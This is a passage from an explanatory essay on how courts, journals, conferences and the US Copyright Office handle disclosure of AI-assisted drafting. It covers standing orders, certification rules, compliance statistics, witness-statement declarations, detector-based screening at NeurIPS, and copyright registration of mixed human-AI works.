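His approach has a practical advantage over listing passages in advance. A lawyer who has kept her prompts, the replies and each version of a brief can answer whichever question later matters, such as who first cited a case or who last reworded a concession. With only a list of line numbers, she could answer one question, under whatever attribution rule she used at filing. The prompts alone would be much less useful, because they show what she asked for but not what became of the reply. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, in the same district, requires records of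 the prompts and a certificate that the lead trial lawyer has personally verified any AI-generated content.

The Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, now has a rule for the whole court, which the Civil Justice Council also quotes. Under the court's September 2024 local rules, a lawyer who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page under a set heading. The lawyer has to identify which parts were prepared with AI only if the judge directs it.

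This spares most lawyers the work of marking passages that nobody will look at. But a judge may not ask until weeks after the lawyer wrote the brief. A lawyer who kept no drafts will then have to rely on memory, which Zindulka and colleagues found unreliable after only a week.

### Certifying that somebody has checked

Judge S. Kato Crews of Colorado has a standing order that, unusually, addresses the editing of AI-drafted text. Since February 2024 it has required a certificate with motions to dismiss, motions for summary judgment and any motion the other side opposes. The lawyer must certify either that AI drafted no portion of the filing, or that a person has checked any language AI drafted, "even if later edited by a human being", against printed case reports or traditional legal databases. Crews strikes any of these motions filed without a certificate.

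Under this wording, a lawyer can't make AI text her own by changing a few words. The rule works for heavily edited text because she never has to identify which language came from the AI. If she can't remember which paragraphs a model wrote, she can check all of them and sign. The order is less clear about text that a person drafted and a model polished, since she may honestly believe that AI drafted none of it.

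The cases cited in *Mata* didn't exist, and a rule can address that problem without mentioning authorship. Since June 2023, Judge Michael Baylson of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania has required lawyers to disclose whether they used AI "in any way" and to certify every citation to the law or the record. A lawyer who has checked every citation doesn't need to know which ones came from the model. Hawaii's federal judges went further in November 2023 with an order about "unverified sources", which covers both AI-written briefs and generic briefs that people write for money and post online. A court can't trust the citations in either until someone has checked them.

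The newest rules are of this kind. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges now require filers to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Filers who ignore the rule could lose their case.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, proposed its rule in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian account that draws on Reuters, anyone who prepared a filing with AI would certify that a person had checked that the authorities exist, the quotations are right, and the citations and legal analysis are reliable. The legal analysis is much harder to certify than the rest, because competent lawyers will agree on whether a case exists but may well disagree about whether an analysis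 of it is sound.

The Tenth Circuit posted its final rule on November 20, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they don't, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees. No other federal appeals court has a rule specifically about AI. The Fifth Circuit proposed one in 2023 but dropped it the next year after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough.

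A few judges have banned AI. Judges Christopher Boyko and Michael Newman, both in Ohio, did so in 2023 and threatened violators with penalties including dismissal of the lawsuit. Both bans exempt information gathered from legal databases and from search engines such as Google and Bing. Search engines now write answers as well as list links, so a lawyer could stay within the exemption and still rely on AI text.

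### Three or four declarations in 28,000 filings

The best evidence on compliance comes from Canada. In late 2023, its Federal Court issued a notice requiring litigants who used AI in their submissions to declare it at the document level. According to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said on a podcast that the court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and "only three or four" of them declared any use of AI.

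That is about one filing in 7,000. Crampton offered three possible explanations: people weren't using AI to draft their submissions, didn't know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. It's unclear how much each contributed, because nobody knows how many of the filings involved AI. But the first explanation can hardly be the main one. Even if only 1% of the filings had involved AI, the court should have received about 280 declarations, so only about one user in 70 would have complied.

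Some indirect evidence suggests that well over 1% of people who prepare court documents use AI. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, run by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% had used AI in that role. The comparison is loose because the respondents were experts rather than lawyers, were surveyed a year later, and were mostly in another country. Those differences still don't easily explain the gap between 20% and one in 7,000.

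Crampton's reason for wanting declarations may also help explain why he gets so few. He said that if a lawyer declares AI use, the other side may examine each citation much more carefully instead of assuming that the case exists and supports the point. That scrutiny helps the court, but lawyers can avoid it by not declaring. Some lawyers may also believe that their use of AI doesn't count, like the participants in the postcard study who compared AI to Word.

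Span-level orders give lawyers even more reason to stay quiet, because complying takes more work and points the opponent to particular lines. They are also harder to enforce. A clerk can easily see that a certificate is missing, and Starr and Crews both provide for striking filings that lack one. But if a notice lists pages 4 and 9 and should also have listed page 12, the omission is hard to catch, because detectors can't reliably identify AI contributions in edited text and the judge normally has no access to the lawyer's drafts. Vaden's order lets any party file a motion for relief based on what a notice discloses, but this helps only against someone who has made a disclosure.

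In practice, courts find undisclosed AI use through other problems, such as fabricated citations. Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice* discusses *Moore v. City of Del City*, which the Tenth Circuit decided in December 2025. A woman representing herself in an employment case had cited eleven decisions that didn't exist and misdescribed others. The court upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit because she had missed a deadline and hadn't challenged that ground, and it dismissed her appeal as a sanction for the citations. It ordered her to include a statement under penalty of perjury in every future filing there.

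The fault in both *Moore* and *Mata* was the invented citations, which the courts could establish by looking up the cases, without deciding who had written which sentence. If any court has ruled on whether a lawyer marked the right lines, the ruling has attracted very little notice. The ambiguous wording in the span-level orders is therefore largely untested, and a lawyer who wants to know whether polishing counts as drafting has no body of decisions to consult.

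Henderson reports that the number of court cases with invented citations fell worldwide in 2026, according to Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who tracks them. Charlotin credits greater awareness and better models. Standing orders may have contributed to the awareness, but so did several years of news stories about humiliated lawyers, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

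### Did judges need new rules at all?

Grossman and her co-authors, one of whom is a retired federal judge, argued in 2023 that individual standing orders were the wrong remedy, largely because of duties American lawyers already have. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law, and a court can sanction them if they haven't. Professional conduct rules also require competence, candor towards the court and protection of clients' confidences. A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented cases has already broken several of these rules. Grossman and her co-authors doubt that one judge's order would deter lawyers who aren't deterred by Rule 11.

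Some judges agree. In his standing order on AI, Judge Iain Johnston of Illinois cites their article and does little except tell everyone to follow Rule 11 and the other existing rules. In Texas, Judge Fred Biery reminded lawyers that by signing a filing they vouch for everything in it, "regardless of drafting methodology employed".

Other judges draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already have to check their filings, but that the court keeps seeing AI-assisted ones that nobody has checked. Lawyers who overlook this duty may need a reminder when they sign. Starr gave a more principled reason, which is that lawyers swear an oath to set aside their biases and uphold the law, while an AI system takes no oath and owes no loyalty to a client or to the truth. Soto's order uses much the same language. This is a good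 reason for a person to check the text, but it doesn't explain why the court needs the line numbers afterwards.

The argument from existing duties is strongest against certificates, which mostly repeat what a signature already means. It is weaker against span-level disclosure, because Rule 11 doesn't require lawyers to reveal who or what drafted a paragraph, so a page-and-line notice gives the judge new information. The objection to span-level disclosure therefore has to be that the information is unclear or too burdensome to provide, and Grossman and colleagues argue both.

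They ask whether a lawyer has to report using Grammarly to revise her prose, or a legal database that uses AI to interpret her search but can't invent a case. Baylson's order, which refers to AI in general, could cover both. Kang and Vaden avoided some of this uncertainty with narrower definitions, but such definitions become outdated. Kang exempts grammar checkers, yet by August 2023 Grammarly was already calling itself a "generative AI writing assistant". Grossman and her co-authors correctly predicted that search engines and word processors would soon have language models built in. They also predicted that a rule tied to a particular technology would need constant revision. In 2026 the Civil Justice Council warned that it might soon be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer had used AI, because so many legal tools now include it.

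Their third concern is at what point a duty to report AI use begins to intrude on attorney work product, the materials a lawyer prepares for a case, which American law largely protects from the other side. A yes-or-no declaration reveals very little, but a list of the passages AI contributed to could show an opponent which arguments a lawyer thought routine enough to delegate, or which she was struggling with. Her prompts would reveal far more, since she might have asked a model to find the weakest point in her own case. Kang's approach protects her better than Soto's as long as nobody asks for the records, but much worse if the court orders her to hand over all of them.

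Inconsistent orders also make compliance harder, because a lawyer with cases before several judges has to find out which orders apply, and each might define AI differently. Grossman and colleagues also worry that the threat of sanctions will scare people away from tools that could make litigation cheaper, especially people who can't afford a lawyer. They would prefer a single rule for each court, adopted after public comment, and plain warnings on court websites. American courts have moved partly in this direction. The Northern District of Texas now has a rule for the whole court, and the Tenth Circuit took public comments before adopting its own.

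They make one exception, for people who represent themselves. They see no problem with requiring these people to disclose AI help, and compare this to existing rules in some places about lawyers who secretly write filings for them. The exception follows from their main argument, because an unrepresented person has no professional license to lose, but it puts the duty to disclose on the people least likely to have read the rule.

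### Why England would treat witnesses differently

The Civil Justice Council had watched these experiments, and in its February 2026 interim report it varied its question by type of document. For most types, it asked only who takes responsibility for the document.

The council proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in statements of case, which set out a party's claim or defense, or in skeleton arguments, which outline the legal submissions for a hearing. This exemption would apply only if the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. That lawyer already answers to a regulator and can face penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings. Requiring a declaration would mean deciding which uses to disclose, and the working group couldn't agree about legal research software. The council also expected declarations to cause delay by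 prompting further questions. It was wary even of making lawyers name the tool they had used, because readers might think the tool was responsible for the content.

Trial witness statements are different because they are meant to tell the court what a witness remembers. English rules require them to be in the witness's own words, as far as practicable. The business courts' stricter rules allow a lawyer to draft the statement, but the lawyer must not go beyond the notes or recording of what the witness said, and should avoid leading questions. These rules predate chatbots and exist because human lawyers also improve their witnesses' evidence.

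Suppose a witness to a collision tells her solicitor, "The van came round pretty fast, I think." A model changes this to "The van came round the corner at speed." The new version is probably what she meant, but it leaves out her doubt, so an opposing barrister who reads the statement won't know to ask about it. Marking "at speed" as machine-written wouldn't help much, because the important change was removing "I think".

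The interim report therefore proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the statement's content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Transcription would still be allowed. Keeping AI out of the editing avoids the problem of dividing up co-edited text. New South Wales has a similar rule. According to the interim report, a practice note from the state's chief justice requires affidavits and witness statements to state that AI was not used to generate their content. For written submissions, where AI is allowed, the author must verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant.

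Lawyers who responded to the English consultation largely supported adding no new requirements for pleadings. Reed Smith's *A I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement* reports that the Civil Justice Council's June 30 update found a strong consensus that existing professional duties were sufficient for them. For witness statements, however, Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports respondents' concerns that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". It adds that the working group was still considering at that stage whether any form of disclosure would help or merely complicate matters.

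The final report appeared in October 2026 and kept the basic division. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents. A witness of fact, who testifies about what happened, would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. The working group's aim, quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), is to ensure that the evidence is in the witness's own words. The group was concerned with the result of using AI rather than the use itself. Carolino (2026) points out in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration wouldn't rule out any particular tool.

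The new wording is narrower than the interim version in that a witness could presumably still sign if a model had only corrected her spelling, since that rephrases nothing of substance. But it is also broader, because "influenced" covers words she typed herself. If a chatbot asked her whether the van had been speeding, and she then wrote that it had, the declaration could be false. The interim version, which was about generating content, might not have covered this.

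The declaration is also harder to sign honestly. A chatbot's suggestions could influence a witness without her noticing, as an assistant's suggestions seem to have influenced writers in the study by Bhat and colleagues, so she could declare in good faith that nothing had influenced her. She may also not know what software her solicitor used to turn an interview into a draft. Under the interim report's proposal, the lawyer would have made the declaration in ordinary civil cases. The lawyer is more likely to know about the software, though perhaps not about what the witness did at home.

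A recording of the original interview would settle many such doubts. The interim report acknowledged that AI-prepared statements could mislead the court if there were no duty to keep notes or audio.

A separate rule would let expert witnesses use AI in forming their opinions, but if it has generated or influenced the substance of a report, they would have to declare this in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. The interim report mentioned an American case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted misinformation. An engineer might disclose, for example, that a model chose which twelve earlier pipe failures to compare with the one in dispute. The other side could then ask how the model chose them and which ones it left out, without needing to know which sentences the model had written.

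All of this is still a recommendation, which the committee that writes England's civil procedure rules would have to turn into a practice direction. The council has also asked the committee to consider urgently what to do about people who represent themselves, whom the working group's terms of reference did not cover.

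## What do journals and conferences ask authors to declare?

Academic editors, like judges, began writing rules about AI in 2023. Most ask authors which tool they used and what for, but editors have rarely asked them to identify the passages where they used it.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Nearly all the rules rest on this principle. Xexéo reports that publishers and scholarly societies have generally added that human authors are responsible for the final content and must disclose relevant uses of AI. The publishers and societies disagree about which uses are relevant.

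### What the main rules require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) writes recommendations for medical journals. In January it added a section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which covers editors and reviewers as well as authors.

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and two of the largest are ICLR and NeurIPS. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a large language model (LLM). Its 2027 policy, *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, has a list of tasks instead. NeurIPS (2026) set a much stricter rule for position papers, which argue for a view, than for its main track. Many researchers also post papers on arXiv before peer review. arXiv's 2023 policy, which Library Learning Space (2023) reproduced, covers "significant use" of text generators.

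| Rule | What authors must declare | Where | Language editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Which tool they used, and for what purpose | Left to each journal | No exemption stated |
| ICLR, 2026 | Any use of an LLM | In the paper and on the submission form | Must be declared |
| ICLR, 2027 | Use for listed research tasks, such as proposing hypotheses | In a compulsory section of the paper, and partly on the form | Disclosure only recommended |
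| NeurIPS, main track | LLMs that are an important, original or non-standard part of the method | In the description of the experiments | Exempt |
| NeurIPS, position papers | How they used AI, and that they used it only for copy-editing or similar changes | At submission | Allowed, but must be declared |
| arXiv, 2023 | Significant use of text generators | In the paper | Depends on what counts as "significant" |

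Suppose the water company's analyst turns her leakage report into a conference paper. A model drafted most of it from her outline and later tightened nearly every sentence. For ICLR 2026 she would have had to declare both uses. For 2027 she could leave both out, because ICLR only recommends disclosing drafting and editing for readability. NeurIPS's main track probably wouldn't require her to declare either use, since the model played no part in her method. Its position paper track would reject the paper, because a person didn't write most of it.

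ICLR's new list ranks tasks more by how much they shape the research than by how much text they produce. Authors must disclose AI help with proofs, hypotheses or the interpretation of results. The compulsory list also includes "assist with translation", but ICLR doesn't specify whether that means translating study materials or the paper itself. If it means the paper, an author who writes in Portuguese and has a model translate the paper must declare it, but an author who has a model draft the introduction doesn't have to.

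In ICLR's sample disclosure, authors name both the compulsory tasks for which they used AI and those for which they did not. An author who wanted to hide AI use would therefore have to write a false statement instead of leaving something out. But authors don't have to follow the sample.

The policies of general journals and big publishers are closer to ICMJE's. *Science* lets authors use AI for writing help if they clearly declare it at submission, according to He and Bu (2025) in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*. Xexéo reports that Elsevier allows AI in manuscript preparation with human oversight and disclosure. *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence* shows that Springer previously told authors to document LLM use in the Methods section. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, now treats AI-assisted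 copy-editing separately from generative work, according to Xexéo.

None of these rules requires authors to mark spans in the text. The closest is guidance from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, which, according to Xexéo, requires authors to name the AI system, identify the specific sections that used AI-generated content, and explain the level of use. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires a published statement of "which elements of the work" AI generated, and an element could be anything from a figure to a paragraph.

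Section-level disclosure would be easy enough for the unedited appendix to the leakage report. It would be harder for the introduction, which the analyst wrote and a model reworded. Whether the introduction "used AI-generated content" depends on the attribution rule, as Judge Soto's line numbers did.

### Why ask authors who already answer for everything?

Editors who care how authors write their papers give several reasons, though an editor could reasonably not care if the authors are responsible for every sentence.

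ICLR based its 2026 disclosure rule on its code of ethics, which requires authors to acknowledge all contributions to the research. The organizers counted an LLM's help as a contribution. Editors and reviewers at the Royal Society's journals decide whether a particular use of AI was appropriate, so they need to know about it.

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track were more worried about reviewers' time. They pointed out that a reader can't tell from the text whether an author checked every line of a model's output and used the model only to rephrase the author's own ideas, so reviewers have to do the checking. Preprint server moderators have a similar problem and less time per paper. Cohen (2026), introducing the AI policy of SocArXiv, a social science server, wrote that its moderators wanted protection from "slop that dilutes our work" without spending too long on each submission.

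These reasons are compatible with holding authors fully responsible, which settles who is to blame after someone finds an error. Disclosure is supposed to help earlier, when an editor or reviewer is deciding how closely to check a paper, and it can do that only if it distinguishes some papers from others. ICMJE describes AI use as "ubiquitous", and if nearly every manuscript includes the sentence "We used ChatGPT to improve the language", an editor learns almost nothing from it.

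Resnik and Hosseini (2025), whose position Xexéo summarizes, sort disclosures into mandatory, optional and unnecessary. They would decide based on whether the use of AI was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. Correcting a comma meets none of these criteria in any useful sense, which is one argument for exempting routine language help.

Another argument against requiring authors to disclose polishing is fairness to people who write in a second language. They have more reason to use a model for their prose, so the rule applies mostly to them. It also harms them most if readers think less of papers that disclose AI.

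Polishing can change a claim, as it did in the lawyer's memo. An exemption for language help would let authors leave such a change undeclared.

But a declaration wouldn't catch an altered claim either, because "We used AI to edit language" would also be true of thousands of papers in which the editing did no harm. Someone has to compare the sentence with the data, and the author is best placed to do that. So exempting language help probably deprives readers of little useful information, provided that authors reread the edited text.

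Deciding where language help ends is harder. The *Programming Journal*'s *Use of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes between tools that create content from a prompt alone and more limited tools, such as grammar checkers and translators, that work on existing text. According to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* (2026), the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) let authors use AI to revise or translate abstracts for its 2026 annual meeting, but required a sentence of disclosure if AI produced new text. Both distinctions are clear when a model does only one of these things, but a model that improves a rough paragraph works on existing text and may also add a new sentence.

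### How many authors declare anything?

The European Association of Science Editors (EASE), in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), urged journals to monitor whether authors followed the journals' AI policies and to report on it regularly. Some figures on compliance now exist, though most come from outside researchers.

In the largest study, He and Bu checked 5,114 leading journals for AI policies in January 2025. They found that 3,556 required disclosure of AI use, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy they could identify. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

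They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, first by keyword and then with an LLM that checked whether each passage was about AI help with writing. Only 76 papers, or about one in 1,000, disclosed such help. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

To estimate how many authors had used AI, He and Bu looked at adjectives in abstracts. Models favour some adjectives more than people do, so the frequency of each one in a large group of abstracts should be a blend:

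observed frequency = α × frequency in AI text + (1 − α) × frequency in human text

Suppose an adjective appears once in every 1,000 human abstracts and 21 times in every 1,000 AI abstracts. If it now appears four times in every 1,000, α is 0.15, because 0.15 × 21 + 0.85 × 1 = 4. The actual method uses all the adjectives together and picks the α that makes the observed frequencies most likely.

For early 2025, He and Bu put the ratio of use to disclosure at about 40 to 1, so their estimate of use must have been around 17%. The upward trend in use is solid, because they got closely matching results by counting 110 words typical of AI and by measuring which words had become unexpectedly common since 2022. The ratio is less certain, for two reasons.

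α estimates the share of text written by AI, but the 40-to-1 ratio treats it as the share of papers that used AI. α would be much the same whether a model wrote one in six abstracts entirely or a sixth of the wording in every abstract. In the second case, far more authors have used AI, so the gap is wider than 40 to 1. People may also have picked up some of these adjectives from reading AI text, which would make the gap narrower.

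Second, an author who disclosed nothing may not have broken a rule. Some journals had no policy, a few take declarations in a cover letter or submission system that readers don't see, and He and Bu couldn't distinguish polishing from drafting. But even if nine out of ten AI users had a good reason not to disclose, the remaining 1.7% of papers would still be about four times the 0.43% that disclosed.

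The study's title refers to another finding, that AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without policies. This is weak evidence that the policies failed, since almost all of them allow AI and only require authors to declare it. It is more telling that two-thirds of the papers with disclosures came from journals with policies, when about 70% of the journals had one. A policy therefore seems to have made little difference to whether authors disclosed, unless journals with policies publish an unusually small share of the papers.

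Individual publishers have better evidence in some ways, because they can see what authors told them at submission. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran Pangram's commercial detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals between 2021 and 2024. It flagged 2,749 abstracts from 2024, or 23%, but only 40 of the 18,467 from before ChatGPT's release, or 0.22%. At that earlier rate, about 26 of the abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false alarms.

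This estimate is more trustworthy than one based on adjectives, at least if human writing hasn't changed much since 2022. But as with the adjective-based estimate, Evanko and Di Natale couldn't distinguish text that a model had written from text that it had translated or edited. They also found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, which fits the fairness argument for exempting language help.

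AACR requires authors to disclose AI use at submission. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) excerpts a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors who used AI disclosed it. An AI-text detector flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts from the first half of 2025, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions. Even 25% may overstate the disclosure rate, since some of the disclosures may have come from authors whose abstracts the detector didn't flag.

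Disclosure rates are similar at medical journals. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarizes two research letters, which found that between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors submitting to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed using AI. At JAMA's journals, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language. HKUST Library reports that in computer science, up to 22% of papers in one collection showed signs of LLM use, but a manual check of 200 papers found disclosures in about 1%.

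Authors therefore seem much more willing to disclose when they submit a paper than in its published text. The comparison is rough because the fields and dates differ, but it fits the postcard experiments, in which more people named the AI when the form listed it as an option. The rate is still low, and a declaration that goes only to the editor doesn't inform readers.

### What happens when organizers check

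In 2026, the chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track decided they couldn't rely on declarations. They ran Pangram's detector on 969 submissions, rejected 178 (18.4%) without review, and said they would reject another 123 unless their authors produced evidence.

The detector splits a paper into windows of text and labels each one, and the paper's score is the share of windows it flags. Scores depended heavily on window size. With windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%, but with windows of about 100 words, only 2.2% did. NeurIPS chose the smaller size because one short stretch of AI text might get a whole long window flagged. It decided against 50-word windows because, at that size, ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT averaged a score of only 62%.

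Submissions whose authors had declared AI use were rejected if they scored 90% or more. The threshold was 50% for authors who had declared that they didn't use AI or had declared nothing, and 22 submissions failed on that ground. A submission that scored 60% could therefore stay in if its authors had admitted using AI. This gives authors an unusual reason to be honest, since under most disclosure rules honesty brings only extra scrutiny.

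The chairs also sorted types of AI use by whether they broke the rule. Proofreading was clearly allowed, and having a model write a passage from a one-sentence plan was clearly forbidden. They classed "hybrid revision", in which a person and a model both shape the prose over several turns, as "borderline permissible". So even a rule that NeurIPS wrote specifically about who writes the text doesn't clearly allow or forbid co-editing.

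Their appeals process does better, because it uses a process record. Authors had to supply a version history and identify three points in it:

1. a version from before the AI's edits, showing that they had developed the substance themselves;
2. the version immediately after the AI's largest edits;
3. the paper as they submitted it.

Authors then had to show that the AI's edits added no new substance, and that their own later edits showed proper checking. The test is about claims, so someone with all three versions can apply it without deciding who wrote a sentence that both the author and the AI have rewritten. The analyst would fail, because her first version is a page of headings and notes and the second has six pages of argument. A colleague who wrote six rough pages and had a model rewrite every sentence might pass, although a rule that credits each sentence to whoever last rewrote it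 would attribute the whole paper to the model.

The disadvantage is that the burden falls on authors, including any the detector has wrongly flagged, and those who kept no versions have nothing to show. NeurIPS accepts this and expects such audit trails to become normal.

ICLR used detectors more cautiously in 2026. It announced that it would reject papers for extensive undisclosed LLM use, but a detector's result only led a senior reviewer to examine the paper more closely. The organizers would act only if the reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

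arXiv has gone further in the same direction. Since 2026, authors who post unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension, and the evidence has to be "incontrovertible", its scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, put the principle simply in a post that 404 Media quoted: errors in AI output that authors include are the authors' responsibility. As with the invented cases in *Mata*, a moderator can establish the fault without knowing who wrote the rest of the paper. An author who declared the AI use but left in a fake reference would still be in trouble.

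### Proposals for saying more

Several researchers think the rules fail partly because authors lack a good vocabulary for describing their use of AI. The simplest remedy is to divide the work into roles. The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) framework, as Xexéo describes it, has authors name their tools and state what AI did under headings such as methodology, data analysis, interpretation, and writing and editing. It resembles CRediT, a standard list of roles that journals use to show which human author did what. Another scheme, DAISY, turns the questions into a form. When its developers tried it with authors, disclosures became more complete, and authors weren't necessarily less comfortable disclosing.

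Role-based schemes don't link contributions to specific passages. That matters little for a co-edited paper, and authors can probably fill in the headings accurately. The analyst may not remember who suggested a particular sentence, but she knows that a model did the drafting and that she checked the figures.

Xexéo wants more detail than this. Under his scheme, an author could include a line such as "paragraph 12: |F2|G1|E3|" in a footnote or appendix to show that AI corrected the grammar and completed some phrases, and that a person reviewed all of it. Software could turn the codes into margin icons or a written statement for a publisher.

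The codes describe what happened to a paragraph and don't assign it an owner, so they can apply to overlapping contributions without contradiction. The lawyer's sentence about filing errors might be F3 for local polishing, G4 for a back-and-forth with the model, and E3 if she reread the result. But no code records that she reversed the model's false claim, so a lawyer who had accepted the claim and only asked for two rounds of polishing could report the same three codes.

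Xexéo defines the review code E3 as human review of the entire segment, yet gives the paper itself an E3 for full review of its "conceptual structure and main claims". A reader relying on the definition would think that somebody had checked every sentence. The paper also doesn't code its own paragraphs one by one, so the finest level of the scheme remains untried. Xexéo recommends testing whether different people would assign the same codes.

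Tian and Narayanan reject this degree of detail for mathematical research. Authors would name the main AI-assisted components and describe AI's part in each stage, without attributing every step of a proof. Where they ask for more precision is in the checking. Their scale for the reasoning in a proof has four levels:

- **A-0:** nobody has completely checked the essential reasoning.
- **A-1:** the authors or their collaborators have checked or reconstructed all of it.
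- **A-2:** a qualified expert who had no part in producing the proof has checked it.
- **A-3:** a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified it.

Tian and Narayanan say explicitly that signing the usual statement accepting full responsibility does not get an author to A-1. This exposes a gap in most of the journal rules, under which authors promise to answer for the paper but don't have to state what they checked. Tian and Narayanan would not have a theorem published at A-0 except in unusual cases.

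Computations have a separate scale because a proof is only as reliable as its weakest essential step. For example, a model might argue that a theorem holds if it holds in 400 particular cases, and a program might then confirm all 400. The computation may be flawless, but the theorem is provisional if nobody has checked the argument that those 400 cases are enough. A reader who saw only "verified by computer" would be misled.

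Tian and Narayanan sometimes had to infer what AI had done when they classified recent papers in their field. They found that even researchers who were open about using AI often described its role in discovering and verifying results in more detail than its role in writing them up.

Their scheme suits mathematics because a proof has a definite chain of reasoning that someone can finish checking, unlike a history article or a review of the medical literature. Authors in those fields could still state that they had compared every citation with the original source, but each of them would mean something different by "we checked the interpretation".

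## How do publishers, copyright offices and labelling laws draw the line?

A journal can accept "we used ChatGPT to edit the text" without deciding who wrote any particular sentence. Copyright officials in the United States have less freedom, because American copyright protects only what a human created. Someone has to separate the human part of a work from the rest to determine what the copyright covers.

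### Registering a work that a machine partly wrote

Suppose the water company's analyst turns her leakage report into a short book and wants to register the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires her to disclose that the book contains AI-generated text and briefly explain what she contributed. She describes the human writing under "Author Created" and, under "Material Excluded", disclaims any AI-generated material that is more than *de minimis*, a legal term for an amount too small to matter.

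She can easily deal with the appendix that a model wrote in one go, because she excludes it. For the chapters that she and the model both reworked, the Office asks for a description but not for page numbers or a passage-by-passage account. An applicant who can't work out how to complete the form may state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the Office to contact her. The Office receives roughly half a million applications a year, so it presumably can't look closely at many drafting histories.

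The Office looks at who determined the expression. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line, so the Office compares the user to someone instructing a commissioned artist. It took the same view in its January 2025 report, concluding that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

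Copyright works in almost the opposite way to a source-of-claim rule, because it protects how someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The lawyer who corrected her memo by adding "not" would gain no copyright protection for being right, but someone who elegantly reworded a false paragraph might gain some.

The Office's best-known decision on a mixed work concerns *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with text by Kris Kashtanova and images from Midjourney, an AI image generator. In February 2023 the Office replaced the original registration with a narrower one that covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual images. Kashtanova had retouched some of the images, but the Office thought the changes to one character's lips were too slight to protect. In another image, it couldn't tell which expression came from the retouching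 and which from Midjourney, so it didn't decide whether the edits were substantial enough to protect.

The main division was simple because a comic's words and pictures are separate. The retouched image was the closest thing in the case to a co-edited paragraph, and the Office didn't manage to separate the human and AI contributions to it.

For blended prose, it accepts at least three kinds of human contribution:

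- **Modification.** A person changes AI output so much that the changes are themselves creative enough to protect.
- **Arrangement.** A person selects and orders AI-generated material creatively. The protection then covers the arrangement but not the material.
- **Survival.** A person's own writing is still perceptible in what the model produced. U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) names this as one way for AI output to qualify.

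The second has a precedent from 1997, when a federal appeals court considered a book whose words supposedly came from spiritual beings. The court protected the human selection and arrangement of the revelations but not the revelations themselves. In 2024, as WIRED reported, the Office registered on much the same basis a novel that Elisa Shupe had produced largely with ChatGPT. The registration bars others from copying the whole book but doesn't protect its individual sentences.

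Recognising arrangement gives people credit for work that no marked span can show, such as choosing among a model's drafts or deciding the order of the chapters. Protecting the human writing that survives editing would help the analyst, who wrote her introduction before a model polished it. The part of her writing that a reader can still recognise should remain hers, although no word count defines "perceptible". According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, a work doesn't lose its protection when AI is used merely to assist a human author.

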